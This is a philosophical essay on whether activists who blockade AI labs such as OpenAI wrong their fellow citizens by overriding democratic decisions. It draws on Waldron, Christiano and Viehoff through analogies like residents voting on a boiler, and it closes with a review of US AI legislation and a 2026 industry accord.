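In the 2006 article, Waldron divides the reasons for choosing a decision procedure into two kinds. Outcome-related reasons concern how likely the procedure is to reach a good decision. Process-related reasons concern who is entitled to take part, regardless of what they decide. For example, a father is entitled to decide whether his son deserves a scolding, even if a stranger on a bus might judge better. The right to vote is also a process-related reason.

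Waldron then imagines a citizen who thinks that a law violates people's rights and asks why she should "accept, comply, or put up with it". She also asks why some five hundred legislators should decide for everybody, and why those who agreed with her didn't get more weight. He answers that she had an equal vote in choosing the legislators, and that everyone else on the losing side could ask for extra weight too. He argues that the only fair way to treat all these demands is to give each person as much say as is compatible with an equal say for everyone else. He accepts that real elections and legislatures only approximate this.

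The same citizen gets a worse answer if nine judges strike down a law she supports. An elected president chose the judges and elected senators approved them, but she can't vote them out. They also settle their own disagreements by majority vote, although they represent nobody and so have no claim to equal votes on anyone's behalf. Waldron thinks outcome-related reasons don't clearly favor either courts or legislatures, so process-related reasons decide the matter in favor of legislatures, at least where democratic institutions work reasonably well.

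Waldron's argument addresses who should have the last word on a law, but it doesn't yet establish what someone must do once the law is made. Accepting a law, complying with it and putting up with it are different things. A citizen might put up with a law by not asking judges to overturn it, and still break it. A member of Stop AI can sit down in front of OpenAI's door without believing that the Supreme Court should make AI policy.

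In an earlier essay, *Rights and Majorities* (Waldron, 1990), Waldron says that he might vote for a lower speed limit in California because it would save lives, but would think the limit should stay where it was if most people disagreed. He is explaining why officials should follow the vote when they implement a decision. A driver who lost that vote can still keep to the lower speed herself. It would seem wrong for her to park across the freeway to force everyone else to slow down, but the officials' reasons for keeping the current limit don't explain why.

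Estlund reads *Law and Disagreement* as saying that citizens must obey majority decisions, and he doubts that Waldron is entitled to say so. Waldron seems to believe that nobody has authority over a person without a justification that she couldn't reasonably reject. He also seems to believe that people can reasonably disagree about everything in politics, including what makes a procedure fair. Together, these beliefs imply that someone could reasonably reject majority decision itself, so it would have no authority over her.

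At a conference in 1999, Waldron suggested as a solution that a person has a duty to obey a law only if it can be justified to her, but that the state may sometimes enforce it even when it can't be justified to her. Estlund objects that if the state doesn't need a justification that everyone could accept, it could have enforced the best laws without holding a vote. The proposal also doesn't fully support the democratic objection to lawbreaking, which requires protesters to have a duty to obey. If a protester blocking a door reasonably rejected the procedure that produced the law, the police could rightly carry her away, but she would have had no duty to obey when she sat down.

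Estlund would rather say that some sincere objections to majority decision are unreasonable. People who raise those objections would then still have a duty to obey. This would probably include Stop AI, which can hardly reject majority decision altogether while citing polls to show that most people agree with the group.

Latham-Gambi finds another reason to obey in Waldron's work. People should respect the law even when it is unclear and so hasn't settled their disagreement. Latham-Gambi infers that the reason to obey can't simply be that law settles disagreements, and concludes that obeying a law one dislikes is a way to affirm one's commitment to the political community. This reason does apply to individuals, but they can express the same commitment in other ways. A protester who breaks the law openly and turns up for her trial may show more of it than a driver who obeys the speed limit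 only when he sees a police car.

### The natural duty to support just institutions

The missing step may be in *Special Ties and Natural Duties* (Waldron 1993), which Waldron wrote several years before *Law and Disagreement*. There he defends Rawls's claim that everyone has a natural duty "to support and to comply with just institutions that exist and apply to us". A natural duty is one that people have without doing anything to acquire it. Waldron's opponents think that people have a duty to comply with an institution only if they have consented to it or accepted its benefits.

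Waldron's best example is the bombing of the *Rainbow Warrior*, a ship belonging to the environmental group Greenpeace. In 1985, French agents blew it up in Auckland harbor and killed one person. The killing would have been wrong even if New Zealand had had no courts. But French officials then obstructed the investigation, and many people believed they urged their agents to lie under oath. That seems wrong too, although the officials had never agreed to obey New Zealand's laws and had probably gained nothing from them. Waldron concludes that everyone has a duty not to undermine just institutions anywhere.

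People owe more to the institutions that settle their own claims than outsiders do. If a court divides water among five farmers, each farmer must take no more than a fair share and let the court's officials settle disputes about the shares. A stranger from another valley only has to avoid sabotaging the arrangement. These duties apply only if the institution is just and able to do its job, and if there is a good reason to recognize it instead of a rival. The fact that one government is already in charge is usually reason enough.

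Waldron also uses the theory to answer Simmons's example of an institute in Montana that asks a distant philosopher for dues. The institute runs itself fairly, but justice doesn't require anyone to help philosophers find jobs. If the institute instead housed homeless people who were entitled to housing, and nobody else was doing so, Waldron thinks people might have to send it money. He admits this conclusion is uncomfortable.

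According to course notes from Pomona College's *Philosophy 33*, Simmons replies that states invented the principles they claim to administer. A state would then be like an institute that writes a rule, appoints itself to enforce it and charges everyone for it. This is a fair complaint about the borders of states, which often depend on old wars, but it is less convincing as an objection to the need for some common authority. The five farmers would have to settle who gets the water even if no state had ever claimed their valley, and Waldron, following Immanuel Kant, thinks that neighbors who can't settle such disputes will eventually fight over them.

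The theory can supply what the argument about legislatures and courts leaves out:

1. Everyone has a duty to support the just institutions that apply to them.
2. When people disagree about justice, an institution is just only if it settles the disagreement by some form of vote among all the people subject to it.
3. Supporting such an institution includes complying with its decisions, even those that one thinks unjust.

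Therefore people who lose a vote in a just institution have a duty to comply with the result.

Waldron states the first two steps, though he says only that "most of us" accept the second. He comes close to the third in a footnote, where he says that a just system of political choice may require people to put up with policies whose justice they dispute. But the article covers only just institutions, and he leaves open what people owe to states whose institutions are not just.

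The third step is the weakest. A woman can support her public library by voting for its budget and volunteering at its book sale, and still return a novel a week late. Waldron's clearest examples of undermining an institution are lying to a court and bribing judges, which stop courts from doing their work. A sit-in at OpenAI's door doesn't stop Congress from passing laws or a court from hearing cases.

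The duty to let officials settle disputes is a bigger problem for the blockaders. Police and courts exist to settle disputes such as whether protesters may shut a company's door. Kaufmyn refused to move when police told her to, but she later stood trial, so she accepted the court's supervision but not the officers'. If Reichstadter defied a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI, as prosecutors alleged, he rejected a decision a court had already made about him. Waldron's theory therefore supports a stronger objection to returning in defiance of a court order than to sitting down in the first place.

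Waldron's argument supports a weaker objection to some protesters from abroad. He considers a Bangladeshi who interferes with a rich country's institutions in order to replace them with fairer ones that would take account of people like him. Waldron says that perhaps nobody would have a moral basis for condemning this. If American labs are putting everyone on Earth at risk, someone from Dhaka who blocks a door in San Francisco could make a similar claim. She would have to show that her protest made her and others like her more likely to get a say.

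### When people disagree about the facts

Most of Waldron's examples, such as abortion and hate speech, are disagreements about rights, whereas disagreements about AI are partly about what will happen. The vote on the dam could involve both kinds. Suppose Ben votes for the dam because he is sure it will hold. Carla gives it a one-in-a-hundred chance of bursting but votes for it because she thinks the water is worth the risk. David accepts Carla's estimate and votes against. He disagrees with Ben about how likely the dam is to burst and with Carla about how much danger people may impose on their neighbors, but his one vote opposes both.

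The argument from equal respect fits David's dispute with Carla better than his dispute with Ben. Nobody is entitled to have her guess about the strength of concrete count for as much as an engineer's. If all five farmers trust the same engineer, they should ask her how likely the dam is to burst, and then vote on whether to accept the risk. Waldron can agree, because he says that if one institution were clearly better at determining what rights people have, this would weigh very heavily in its favor. The same should be true of an institution clearly better at estimating risks.

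People also disagree about whom to trust on AI, just as they would disagree about who deserved Mill's extra votes. A rule that the real experts should decide would therefore fail in the same way as a rule that people should do what is right. Voting may be a poor way to estimate extinction risk, but people still need a policy when they can't agree on the risk or on who should estimate it.

A majority would be easier to respect if it were likely to be right. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, showed when it is. If each of the five farmers has a 60% chance of judging the dam correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 68% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 32% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further. Nobody knows which case better describes voters judging a system that no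 one has built. So the majority can't cite its size as evidence that AI is safe, though an activist also can't assume that voters are worse than chance just because they disagree with her.

Estlund thinks democratic authority needs some connection to good decisions, because fairness alone gives people only weak reasons to comply when they believe a procedure has reached the wrong result. People can judge whether a procedure tends to get things right without knowing the answer in advance, much as scientists judge a method before they know what it will find. For instance, they can check whether people with many different views took part and discussed the evidence. On this view, an activist weakens the duty to obey more by showing that legislators never seriously examined the danger than by showing that they underestimated it. David would have a similar complaint if the others had voted without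 waiting for the engineer's report.

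## Does disobedience treat fellow citizens as inferiors? Thomas Christiano's argument

Estlund would have less respect for a decision that legislators made carelessly. Thomas Christiano, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, cares more about how people treat one another when they disagree. In *The authority of democracy* (2004), and at greater length in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he argues that someone who overrides a democratic decision treats her fellow citizens as her inferiors. Critics of the AI blockades often call the protesters mistaken or reckless, but Christiano's argument suggests a different complaint, that they are arrogant.

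The argument has five premises:

1. The members of a society have equal moral standing, so its laws should advance their interests equally.
2. People disagree about what this requires, they make mistakes, and their judgments tend to favor their own interests.
3. A society must therefore treat people as equals in a way that each of them can see.
4. Giving everyone an equal say in making the laws does this.
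5. Someone who overrides the result puts her own judgment above other people's and treats them as inferiors.

Therefore people have a duty to obey democratic laws, including laws they think mistaken.

### What people can see for themselves

Suppose twenty households own an apartment building and pay for its upkeep from a shared account. Marta, who lives on the fifth floor, manages the account alone. She wants to benefit everyone equally, and she spends most of the year's money on the elevator because three residents with bad knees need it more than anybody needs a better garden. Suppose she is right. Omar, who lives on the ground floor and never takes the elevator, can see only that a woman on the fifth floor is spending his money on it.

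Omar's suspicion is false but reasonable. Marta could easily be wrong about what other people need, and her mistakes will probably favor people who live as she does, since she waits for the elevator every day and rarely sits in the garden. Viehoff explains in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014) that even a correct judgment about how to advance someone's interests equally may look to that person like blatant disrespect.

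Jason Brennan, a philosopher who would give more political power to people who know more, doubts that bias is much of a problem. He notes in *Judgments of Superiority* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2016) that voters overwhelmingly support what they take to be the national interest, not their own. This is a good answer to the charge that voters are selfish, but a person who sincerely wants what is best for the country can still notice some of its needs more than others. A man whose daughter has an incurable disease may honestly believe that the country needs faster AI research, while a healthy young woman may just as sincerely think it can wait.

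Christiano concludes that justice must be done and also "be seen to be done". Lefkowitz (2009), reviewing *The Constitution of Equality*, explains that ordinary people must be able to see that their institutions treat them as equals. Christiano calls this public equality. If the residents vote on the budget, Omar may still think the elevator is a waste of money, but he can count the raised hands and see that his counted for as much as Marta's.

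In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano (2011) names three interests that an equal say protects. The first is an interest in correcting for other people's biases. Omar can use his vote to make up for what Marta doesn't notice from the fifth floor. The second is an interest in being at home in the world, which is easier for people in a building they have helped to run. The third is an interest in having others affirm them as equals, which the others fail to do when they don't bother to ask someone's view.

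An equal say is less appropriate when people have very unequal stakes. Omar's nineteen neighbors, for example, shouldn't get to choose the color of his kitchen. Christiano thinks democracy is especially suitable for what he calls a common world, in which nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are bound up with nearly all of everyone else's. Human extinction would affect everyone's fundamental interests, but most people in the world can't vote for Congress. Christiano says that Canadians, Mexicans and Europeans should have some say in what happens in the United States. For now, he expects them to get it mainly through negotiations between governments. An activist from Toronto could therefore complain more easily than one from San Francisco that she doesn't have an equal say in American law on AI.

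### Whom disobedience wrongs

The residents later meet to discuss the boiler. Marta, who repaired boilers for thirty years, thinks it could explode. An inspector has told the others that it is probably safe, and replacing it in January would leave two elderly residents without heat. They vote 12 to 8 to run it until spring. That night Marta turns it off and padlocks the boiler room.

The seven people who voted with Marta have a complaint against her, and so do the twelve who voted the other way. The seven also thought the boiler was dangerous, but they accepted the result. Marta has decided the matter for all nineteen. Brennan quotes Christiano as writing that someone who refuses to obey a democratic law treats herself "like a god or the others like children". A parent may lock a boiler room without asking the children, but Marta doesn't have that authority over her neighbors.

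Christiano thinks people owe their obedience to one another. Huemer's *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013) quotes him as saying that "Each citizen has a right to one's obedience", and that the democratic assembly therefore has a right to it too. Marta has wronged her neighbors, and she would have wronged them even if the building had no management company to fine her. An activist who overrides a democratic decision about AI likewise wrongs people such as a bus driver in Fresno who helped elect the legislators. OpenAI may have its own complaint about its door. But if the company forgave her and asked prosecutors to drop the charges, the bus driver would still have a complaint, because OpenAI can't forgive her on the driver's behalf.

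This also explains why being right doesn't release someone from the duty. Suppose an engineer takes the boiler apart in spring and finds a crack. Marta was right about the boiler, but on the night of the vote she still treated her neighbors as people whose judgment didn't count. The duty is pro tanto, so the danger of an explosion might outweigh it. But Marta would then have to show that the danger was great enough to justify overriding her neighbors, which is harder than showing that she was right about the boiler.

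### Is knowing better the same as ranking higher?

Suppose Congress debates a ban on smarter-than-human AI and rejects it. The next day, an activist chains a lab's door shut and says most voters haven't understood the risk. She may well be right, since she has studied the subject for years and many voters have never thought about it. Christiano's argument is much less convincing if it implies that she insults them merely by believing this.

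Brennan thinks such beliefs are harmless. He believes that his plumber is better at plumbing than he is, but not that his plumber is a better person, and he says the same about his own knowledge of economics. Huemer argues that people plainly differ in intelligence, in what they know about politics and in how much time they have spent on a question, and that justice doesn't require anyone to pretend otherwise. Someone who rejects the majority's judgment about a law can still believe that everyone has equal rights and that everyone's interests matter equally.

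Huemer and Brennan seem right about this. If it were wrong to believe voters don't understand AI, it would be hard to see why scientists should testify to Congress about it. Marta didn't insult anyone at the meeting by saying she knew more about boilers than they did. A defender of Christiano should say the insult came later, when she acted as if knowing more gave her the right to decide.

Brennan also has an example in which knowing more does seem to give someone the right to take charge. His brother-in-law David, a surgeon, is shopping when another customer starts to choke. David announces that he is a doctor and goes to help. Bob, a bystander with no medical training, protests that he and David are equals and should toss a coin to decide who helps. Brennan thinks Bob should get over himself, and almost everyone would agree.

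But the choking man presumably wants the doctor's help. Suppose instead that David sees a stranger with a weak heart about to eat an enormous steak. He can warn the man, but he can't take the plate away, even if he is certain that the steak will do harm. David knows as much about medicine in the restaurant as he did in the shop, so his knowledge alone can't have entitled him to take charge.

The activist has a stronger case than David does in the restaurant. The man with the steak is risking only his own life, while the labs may be risking hers. This gives her a claim to a say in what the labs do, but it gives the bus driver in Fresno the same claim. Only her greater knowledge could entitle her to more of a say than he has, and the restaurant example suggests that knowing more isn't enough.

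She could answer that she isn't claiming a special right. She thinks anyone who understood the danger should do the same, just as Marta would have been glad if Omar had found the crack and locked the boiler room himself. Viehoff similarly says, more generally, that a person who disobeys an unjust law can offer everyone the same rule: obey democratic decisions unless they are unjust.

But people who disagree about what is unjust would apply that rule differently, as Waldron pointed out about similar rules. One of Marta's neighbors might think the cold was more dangerous than the boiler, cut the padlock and turn the heat back on. Christiano's demand that equality be visible helps here, because the residents can see how many people voted each way but not which of them is right.

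### Who is disrespecting whom?

Huemer's more radical objection is that the majority may be treating the person who disobeys as an inferior. In his example, a professor goes out for drinks with colleagues and graduate students. A student proposes that the professor pay for everyone. He declines, and the others outvote him. When he still refuses, they threaten to lock him in a room. It would be strange to accuse the professor of arrogance for putting his judgment above everyone else's. Huemer says that the others are setting themselves up as his superiors, and that a majority does much the same whenever it passes a law and threatens to punish those who break it.

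Christiano can agree that the professor owes nothing. The vote makes one person pay for everybody, which hardly treats him as an equal, and Christiano thinks a democratic decision loses its authority when it clearly violates public equality. Huemer anticipates this reply with a version in which the professor pays half, his colleagues pay smaller shares, and the students drink free. Most people would still say the others can't force him to pay, even though this looks more like an ordinary tax.

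A better reply is that the drinkers don't need a common decision. Each could pay for what he drank, just as Jones's neighbors could have dug their well without him. The residents do need one, because they can't run the boiler for twelve households and turn it off for the other eight. If the drinkers had ordered pitchers for the table and couldn't agree how to split the bill, a vote would have much more force, though not if it made one person pay for everything.

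Nicholas Shackel, in Practical Ethics' *We voted that you should pay, so pay up*, thinks the problem goes deeper than Huemer suggests. If democracy alone gives laws their authority, he argues, it must do so whatever the laws say, and some democratic laws will violate the respect people are due. A commenter replied that hardly anyone thinks democracy is the only source of political authority. Shackel answered that the burden of proof is on whoever claims that such authority exists. But Christiano doesn't need a second source of authority to meet Shackel's worry, because he uses public equality both to support democratic authority and to limit it.

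Huemer's complaint about coercion is hard for a blockader to use, because she coerces people too. If threatening people is more disrespectful than ignoring their votes, then putting a chain across a door also disrespects the employees who want to get in, and no vote authorized it. Stop AI also wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI, a ban they would have to enforce with threats of punishment. Huemer does allow force against someone threatening unjust violence, and an activist might say the labs are doing something comparable. But many of her fellow citizens would deny this, so she would again have to explain why her judgment should prevail over theirs.

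Huemer also doubts that anyone may enforce a duty to respect other people's judgment. He imagines sitting with friends who admire President Obama. He tells them, "You people are fools and your opinions are worthless", and plugs his ears. He has treated them as inferiors, but they aren't entitled to lock him up for it. This may be a problem for a state that wants to punish disobedience. But the democratic objection claims only that blockades are wrong, not that the police may break them up, and Huemer's friends still have good reason to be angry. His rudeness also leaves them free to vote and have their votes take effect, whereas Marta's padlock made her neighbors' votes useless.

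Huemer argues more successfully against a second argument he finds in Christiano, that people must obey the law to support democracy. One person's disobedience has no noticeable effect on whether a democracy survives. Huemer asks why, if people have a duty to advance everyone's interests equally, he may keep $50 that a good charity could use but not $50 that he owes in taxes. The charity might do more for equality with the money. The obvious answer is that his fellow citizens voted for the tax but not for the donation. That answer relies on the earlier claim that disobedience disrespects their judgment, so the argument about supporting democracy adds little to the question of whether one person may break one law.

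### Is the problem disrespect or unequal power?

Viehoff agrees with Christiano that equality can give people a duty to obey democratic laws, but thinks Christiano gives the wrong reason. In his view, Marta needn't have treated her own judgment as special. She locked the boiler room because the boiler might explode, not because she thought it might. If she was wrong about the boiler, she had no good reason to lock the room, and she would agree. She doesn't think her opinion binds anybody, so she isn't giving it an authority she denies to Omar's.

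Viehoff then asks why respecting someone's judgment should require doing what she votes for. People respect her ability to judge by letting her speak, learn and decide how to live, and perhaps by giving her a vote, but they can do all of this without obeying her. They might defer to her if they thought she was right, but a duty to obey democratic laws matters most when people think the majority is wrong. If they had to treat the result of the vote as correct, they would also have to stop campaigning against it.

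Another possibility is that people owe one another obedience out of respect for their autonomy, or ability to shape their own lives. Viehoff argues that this would be a bad bargain, because each person would gain a tiny share of control over millions of others and lose a large share of control over herself. This is persuasive about laws that govern people's private lives, but less so about AI, where no one has much control of her own to lose. An activist can refuse to use ChatGPT, but she can't decide on her own whether to live in a world with smarter-than-human systems.

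Still, Viehoff's criticism weakens premise 5 by showing that respecting people's judgment doesn't by itself require obeying their votes. Christiano also needs to show that overriding a vote is a way of ruling over people, and Viehoff's own theory shows this better.

Christiano begins with a marriage in which the wife earns far more than her husband and could leave without hardship, while he would struggle alone. She could use this to get her way about where they live and who looks after the children. Even if she always chose what was best for both of them, they wouldn't be living as equals. Spouses who want to live as equals don't even consider using such an advantage.

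Viehoff thinks fellow citizens should relate to one another in the same way. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who want to live as equals must not use power that others lack to settle matters they share.
2. They disagree about many of these matters but need common rules.
3. They can settle such disagreements without using unequal power only if they treat the result of an equal procedure as binding.

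Therefore they have a duty to obey the result, even when they think it mistaken.

In one of Christiano's examples, a taxpayer thinks the tax code would be better if it made an exception for him alone. He may be right, and he could create the exception by not paying. If only the quality of the rules mattered, he should do it. But other people usually can't improve the law single-handedly, and he treats them as equals by not using this power.

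On this account, Marta's mistake was to take advantage of knowing which valve to turn and having a padlock to keep others away from it, not to think that she knew best. Omar, who knows nothing about boilers, couldn't have kept the boiler running if the residents had voted to shut it down. A coin toss could bind the residents just as a vote could, because neither would give Marta more control than Omar. For Viehoff, a vote protects people from unequal rule, whether or not it also expresses respect for their opinions.

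García Gibson (2021), in *Undemocratic Climate Protests*, says that coercive protests give people a kind of control over official decisions that isn't available to everyone affected. AI activists might reply that anyone can buy a chain and block a door, but a single mother may be unable to spend two weeks in jail, and an engineer on a work visa might have to leave the country after an arrest. People also have unequal amounts of free time for lawful protest, but a speaker on the sidewalk leaves the decision to her listeners, while protesters who chain a door take some of it away from them.

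In Viehoff's theory, the strength of the objection depends on how much control the protesters gain. The 2025 blockade at OpenAI gave them almost none, because the office was already shut for the weekend. A blockade that kept researchers out for months would be a clear use of unequal power. The objection is therefore strongest against the blockades that would do most to stop a lab. Christiano's charge doesn't depend on control, since people can treat others as inferiors with a gesture that changes nothing. But it is harder to tell whether such a gesture does this, because the protesters at an empty office may have meant only to get people's attention.

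Kaufmyn's willingness to accept punishment is some evidence against the charge of superiority. Christiano says such willingness is often thought to show good faith and may also show a general fidelity to the law. A person who thought of herself as a god among children would be unlikely to appear for trial before a jury of her fellow citizens. Her willingness to go to jail is a less convincing answer to Viehoff, because if a blockade succeeded in controlling what a lab did, the jail sentence wouldn't give that control back.

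### What if citizens are already unequal?

Activists might say that they can't destroy an equality that doesn't exist. Huemer notes that a small number of journalists, professors, politicians and celebrities dominate public debate. Rich people can buy advertisements or television stations, and the president, unlike Huemer, can call a press conference at any time. Huemer is criticizing another theory of democracy, but the same facts are a problem for Christiano's, because people can see for themselves that some of their fellow citizens have far more influence than they do.

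Huemer also doubts that an equal say is as visible as Christiano thinks. If people need only be able to see that they are equal in some respect, a system that gave everyone the same liberties would pass the test. If they must be able to see that their treatment is just, no system passes, because reasonable people disagree about whether democracy is just. Even "one person, one vote" is open to dispute. The US Senate gives small states more seats per resident than large ones, parties draw districts to suit themselves, and few people can afford to run for office.

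Christiano needs only a standard between these two. Omar must be able to see that a vote gives him as much say as anyone else, without first settling a difficult argument about what people deserve, but he doesn't have to agree that it is the fairest way to run the building. By that standard, an equal vote is easier to recognize than a fair distribution of money. Huemer's examples show that people can also recognize an unequal say, so a country can be more or less publicly equal.

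Christiano admits that liberal democracies "still fall far short of the ideals they profess". He considers a similar worry, that majorities trample on minorities, and replies that giving power to an even smaller minority is unlikely to help. Viehoff thinks every existing democracy is quite unequal, but he argues that its laws can still bind people if obeying them brings citizens closer to equality than acting on their own views would.

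Suppose the owner of the penthouse paid for the inspector's report on the boiler and took five of the residents out to dinner before the vote. Marta can fairly demand another inspection and another vote. But her padlock doesn't restore any of the influence the owner took from Omar. Now both she and the owner have more say than he does. Activists who think the labs have bought too much influence over AI law face the same difficulty, because a blockade may reduce a company's power without giving ordinary voters more.

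The reply doesn't work if the penthouse owner buys every vote. The other residents would then have no real say for Marta to override, and she could reasonably claim that she was resisting him rather than ruling them. Viehoff adds that a democracy loses this kind of authority when people set up its institutions to benefit some members unjustly, or vote only for their own advantage. But he warns that people should ask what would happen under a general rule allowing disobedience in such circumstances, rather than judge each decision separately. If unequal influence were always enough to justify disobedience, the residents who wanted heat could use the same rule to cut Marta's padlock, since she had thirty years' experience and may have swayed the meeting more than they did.

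### How the three arguments differ

Singer, Waldron and Christiano all think that someone can be right about a law and still have a reason to accept defeat, but they disagree about what she does wrong if she refuses. Marta's neighbors might tell her that they would have accepted the result if she had won, which is Singer's complaint. They might say, as Waldron would, that they needed a decision and had a just way to make one. Or they might object that she is treating them like children, which is closer to Christiano's view.

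| | What the disobedient person does wrong | Where the charge is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | She takes back a concession that others go on making. If she took part in the vote, she also lets down people who relied on her to accept the result. | The procedure may be an unfair compromise, or she may break a law without imposing her decision on anyone. |
| Waldron | She fails to support a just institution that settles disagreements by a vote. | A sit-in may leave the institution able to do its work. |
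| Christiano | She puts her own judgment above that of her fellow citizens and treats them as inferiors. | She may think she knows more than they do without claiming a right to rule them. |

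## Does a duty to obey trespass law settle a dispute about AI?

Stop AI's blockades are indirect disobedience, because the protesters broke trespass law to protest about something else. The group does not campaign against that law, and its members would presumably want it enforced if a stranger chained their own front doors shut. In direct disobedience, people break the very law they object to. When Black students in the American South sat down at a lunch counter that a local ordinance reserved for white customers, they did what the ordinance forbade and what they thought everyone should be free to do.

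The charge against a protester doesn't always show which kind of disobedience it was. In 1960, police in Greenville, South Carolina, arrested ten Black students at the lunch counter of a Kress store, and prosecutors charged them with trespass. The Supreme Court overturned the convictions in 1963 because a city ordinance required the counter to be segregated. The students were protesting their exclusion from the counter, which trespass law was used to enforce, whereas the blockaders aren't protesting their exclusion from OpenAI's lobby.

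Supreme Court Justice Abe Fortas argued in *Concerning Dissent and Civil Disobedience* (1968) that Americans are never justified in breaking a law that is not itself the target of their protest. Most scholars disagree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, because some unjust laws and policies can't be disobeyed directly. For example, a gay couple can't break a law against same-sex marriage by marrying, because no ceremony they hold will count as a marriage. Brownlee's *Expert Report for R. v. Breen* (2023) makes a similar point in a climate case and adds that direct action is sometimes possible but unconscionable. She defends indirect disobedience only if it is highly constrained, conscientious and a last resort.

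AI activists cannot disobey directly, because they object to the law's permitting companies to build superintelligence, and nobody can break a permission. But Fortas's rule has the advantage of limiting what protesters may do. Under it, the students could break only the rules of segregation, whereas someone who may break any law to make a point could block the Bay Bridge as easily as OpenAI's door. Indirect protesters therefore need to explain why they chose the law they broke. The blockaders can do this better than most, since they obstruct the company whose work they fear.

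### Whom does the blockader wrong?

Trespass law is a compromise of the kind Singer describes. Everyone gives up the power to shut other people out of their own buildings and gets the same protection in return. Stop AI relies on this compromise when it holds a meeting and no OpenAI engineer chains the door. A member who chains OpenAI's door takes back a concession that the engineers still make. Her excuse is worse than Ruth's would be for taking the newspaper, because Ruth thinks the vote went the wrong way, while the blockader would vote for trespass law herself. But she has blocked only a doorway, and only until the police remove the chain, so she hasn't yet imposed her answer to the dispute about AI.

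Waldron explains why people should respect a decision when they disagree about it. His argument applies to the blockader because, although she agrees with the law of trespass, she disagrees with other people about its exceptions. She thinks the rule against blocking doors shouldn't hold when the people inside may be about to kill everyone. Members of Operation Rescue thought much the same about abortion clinics, and many AI activists who claim an exception for themselves would refuse one to Operation Rescue. People need a common list of exceptions, and it is the job of legislatures and courts to provide one. The blockader wrongs everyone who keeps to that list, though less seriously if she then lets a court decide whether her exception is on it.

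On Christiano's view, someone who breaks a law she disputes puts her own judgment of that law above her neighbors' judgment. The blockader is more like a taxpayer who wants to keep the tax code as it is for everyone but himself, since she doesn't claim to understand trespass better than her neighbors do. Exempting herself may be the more irritating kind of superiority, and to answer that charge she would have to allow the same exception to anyone with equally good reasons. But the accusation that she treats the bus driver in Fresno like a child holds only if he took part in a decision about AI and she set that decision aside.

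All three arguments therefore find something wrong with the blockade, but so far only as much as with any other trespass. Suppose a man double-parks while he delivers a petition for gun control. He wrongs the drivers he holds up, but it would be odd to accuse him of defying the electorate on guns. The accusation makes more sense if he parks across the entrance of a gun shop to stop it from trading, because he is then trying to get by force what he failed to get by law. The blockaders are closer to the second case, since they openly say they want to stop the labs. But whether they are defying the electorate also depends on whether it has made a relevant decision about AI.

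### Has anyone voted to allow superintelligence?

Neither Congress nor any state legislature has voted to let companies build systems that outdo people at everything, so an activist can reply that she is not defying a democratic decision on whether to build them. She can add that the labs were the first to settle the matter without a vote, like a member of the student common room who cancels the old newspaper and orders a new one before anybody has called a meeting. If nobody has a special claim to the last word, the directors of OpenAI don't have one either. Protest can also be directed at companies instead of governments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that scholars count banks, health insurers and private universities among the proper targets of civil disobedience.

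One answer is that a fair procedure also has the authority to leave an activity legal without voting on it. Legislators can't vote on everything, so people may do whatever no law forbids, and they plan accordingly. Shops sell skateboards, for example, without asking Congress for permission. If the lack of a vote entitled people to shut down a business, a father who thought skateboards were lethal would be entitled to chain a skateboard shop's doors shut.

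A second answer is that legislators have already decided who may stop work in a building, even if they have never considered superintelligence. The owner may, as may a judge or an official with the legal power to do it, but a passerby may not. The jury convicted Kaufmyn under California laws that deal with this question, and Congress's silence about AI doesn't change who may lock OpenAI's door.

An example shows the limits of each answer. Marta and Leo live in the same apartment building. Leo repairs scooter batteries at home, and Marta thinks a battery fire could burn the building down. The house rules allow residents to do as they like in their own apartments but forbid them to block one another's doors. While Leo is out, Marta padlocks his door.

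Suppose first that the residents debated a ban on battery repairs last month and rejected it by 12 votes to 8. Rejecting the ban allowed the repairs, so Marta can say that the residents never voted to allow them, but that is a quibble. She has overridden a vote as well as broken the rule about doors, so the twelve have the same complaint as they had about the boiler.

Now suppose that Leo started on Tuesday and nobody has mentioned batteries at any meeting. The twelve can complain that Marta didn't ask them, when she could have knocked on their doors that evening, but not that she overruled them. That is a real complaint but a smaller one, because she skipped the procedure without defying its result. The first answer is weak here, since the residents have not decided to leave batteries alone. The second is as good as before, because Leo can still point to the rule about doors, and Marta needs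 a better excuse for breaking it than that the rules don't mention batteries.

The the case is harder in a third version, where a ban has been on the agenda since spring but the chairwoman ends every meeting before the residents reach it. The other residents could overrule her and haven't, which gives the delay some authority. But Omar can't see how his neighbors would have voted, so he can't see that his opinion counted as much as theirs, and Christiano thinks he should be able to. The delay also favors Leo, who can keep repairing batteries while it lasts, whereas Waldron's argument for majority decision relied on a rule that gave neither side an advantage.

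### AI law in December 2026

Congress seems not to have reached a decision on how to regulate AI. By September 2026, members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, as Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. None had enough support to pass, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, saw no proposal close to a vote. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI", because the country would lose its lead over China.

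Speaker Johnson considered a moratorium and gave a reason for refusing it. House members elected him and can force a vote against his wishes if 218 of them sign a petition. Their failure to do so gives the labs' freedom more authority than it would have if nobody in Washington knew about superintelligence, but less than a recorded vote would. A bill can also fail without most legislators opposing it, because it needs approval from the House, the Senate and usually the president, and a minority of senators can block most bills.

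President Trump has preferred voluntary arrangements. On 29 September 2026, he and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls on frontier models, a company team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by a board committee. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to work out common safety standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

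Trump won an election, so his decision to let the labs police themselves has some democratic authority. But the Accord is a promise by the companies, so a protester who blocks a door doesn't break it. An agreement among six executives to supervise themselves probably doesn't create a duty for anyone else.

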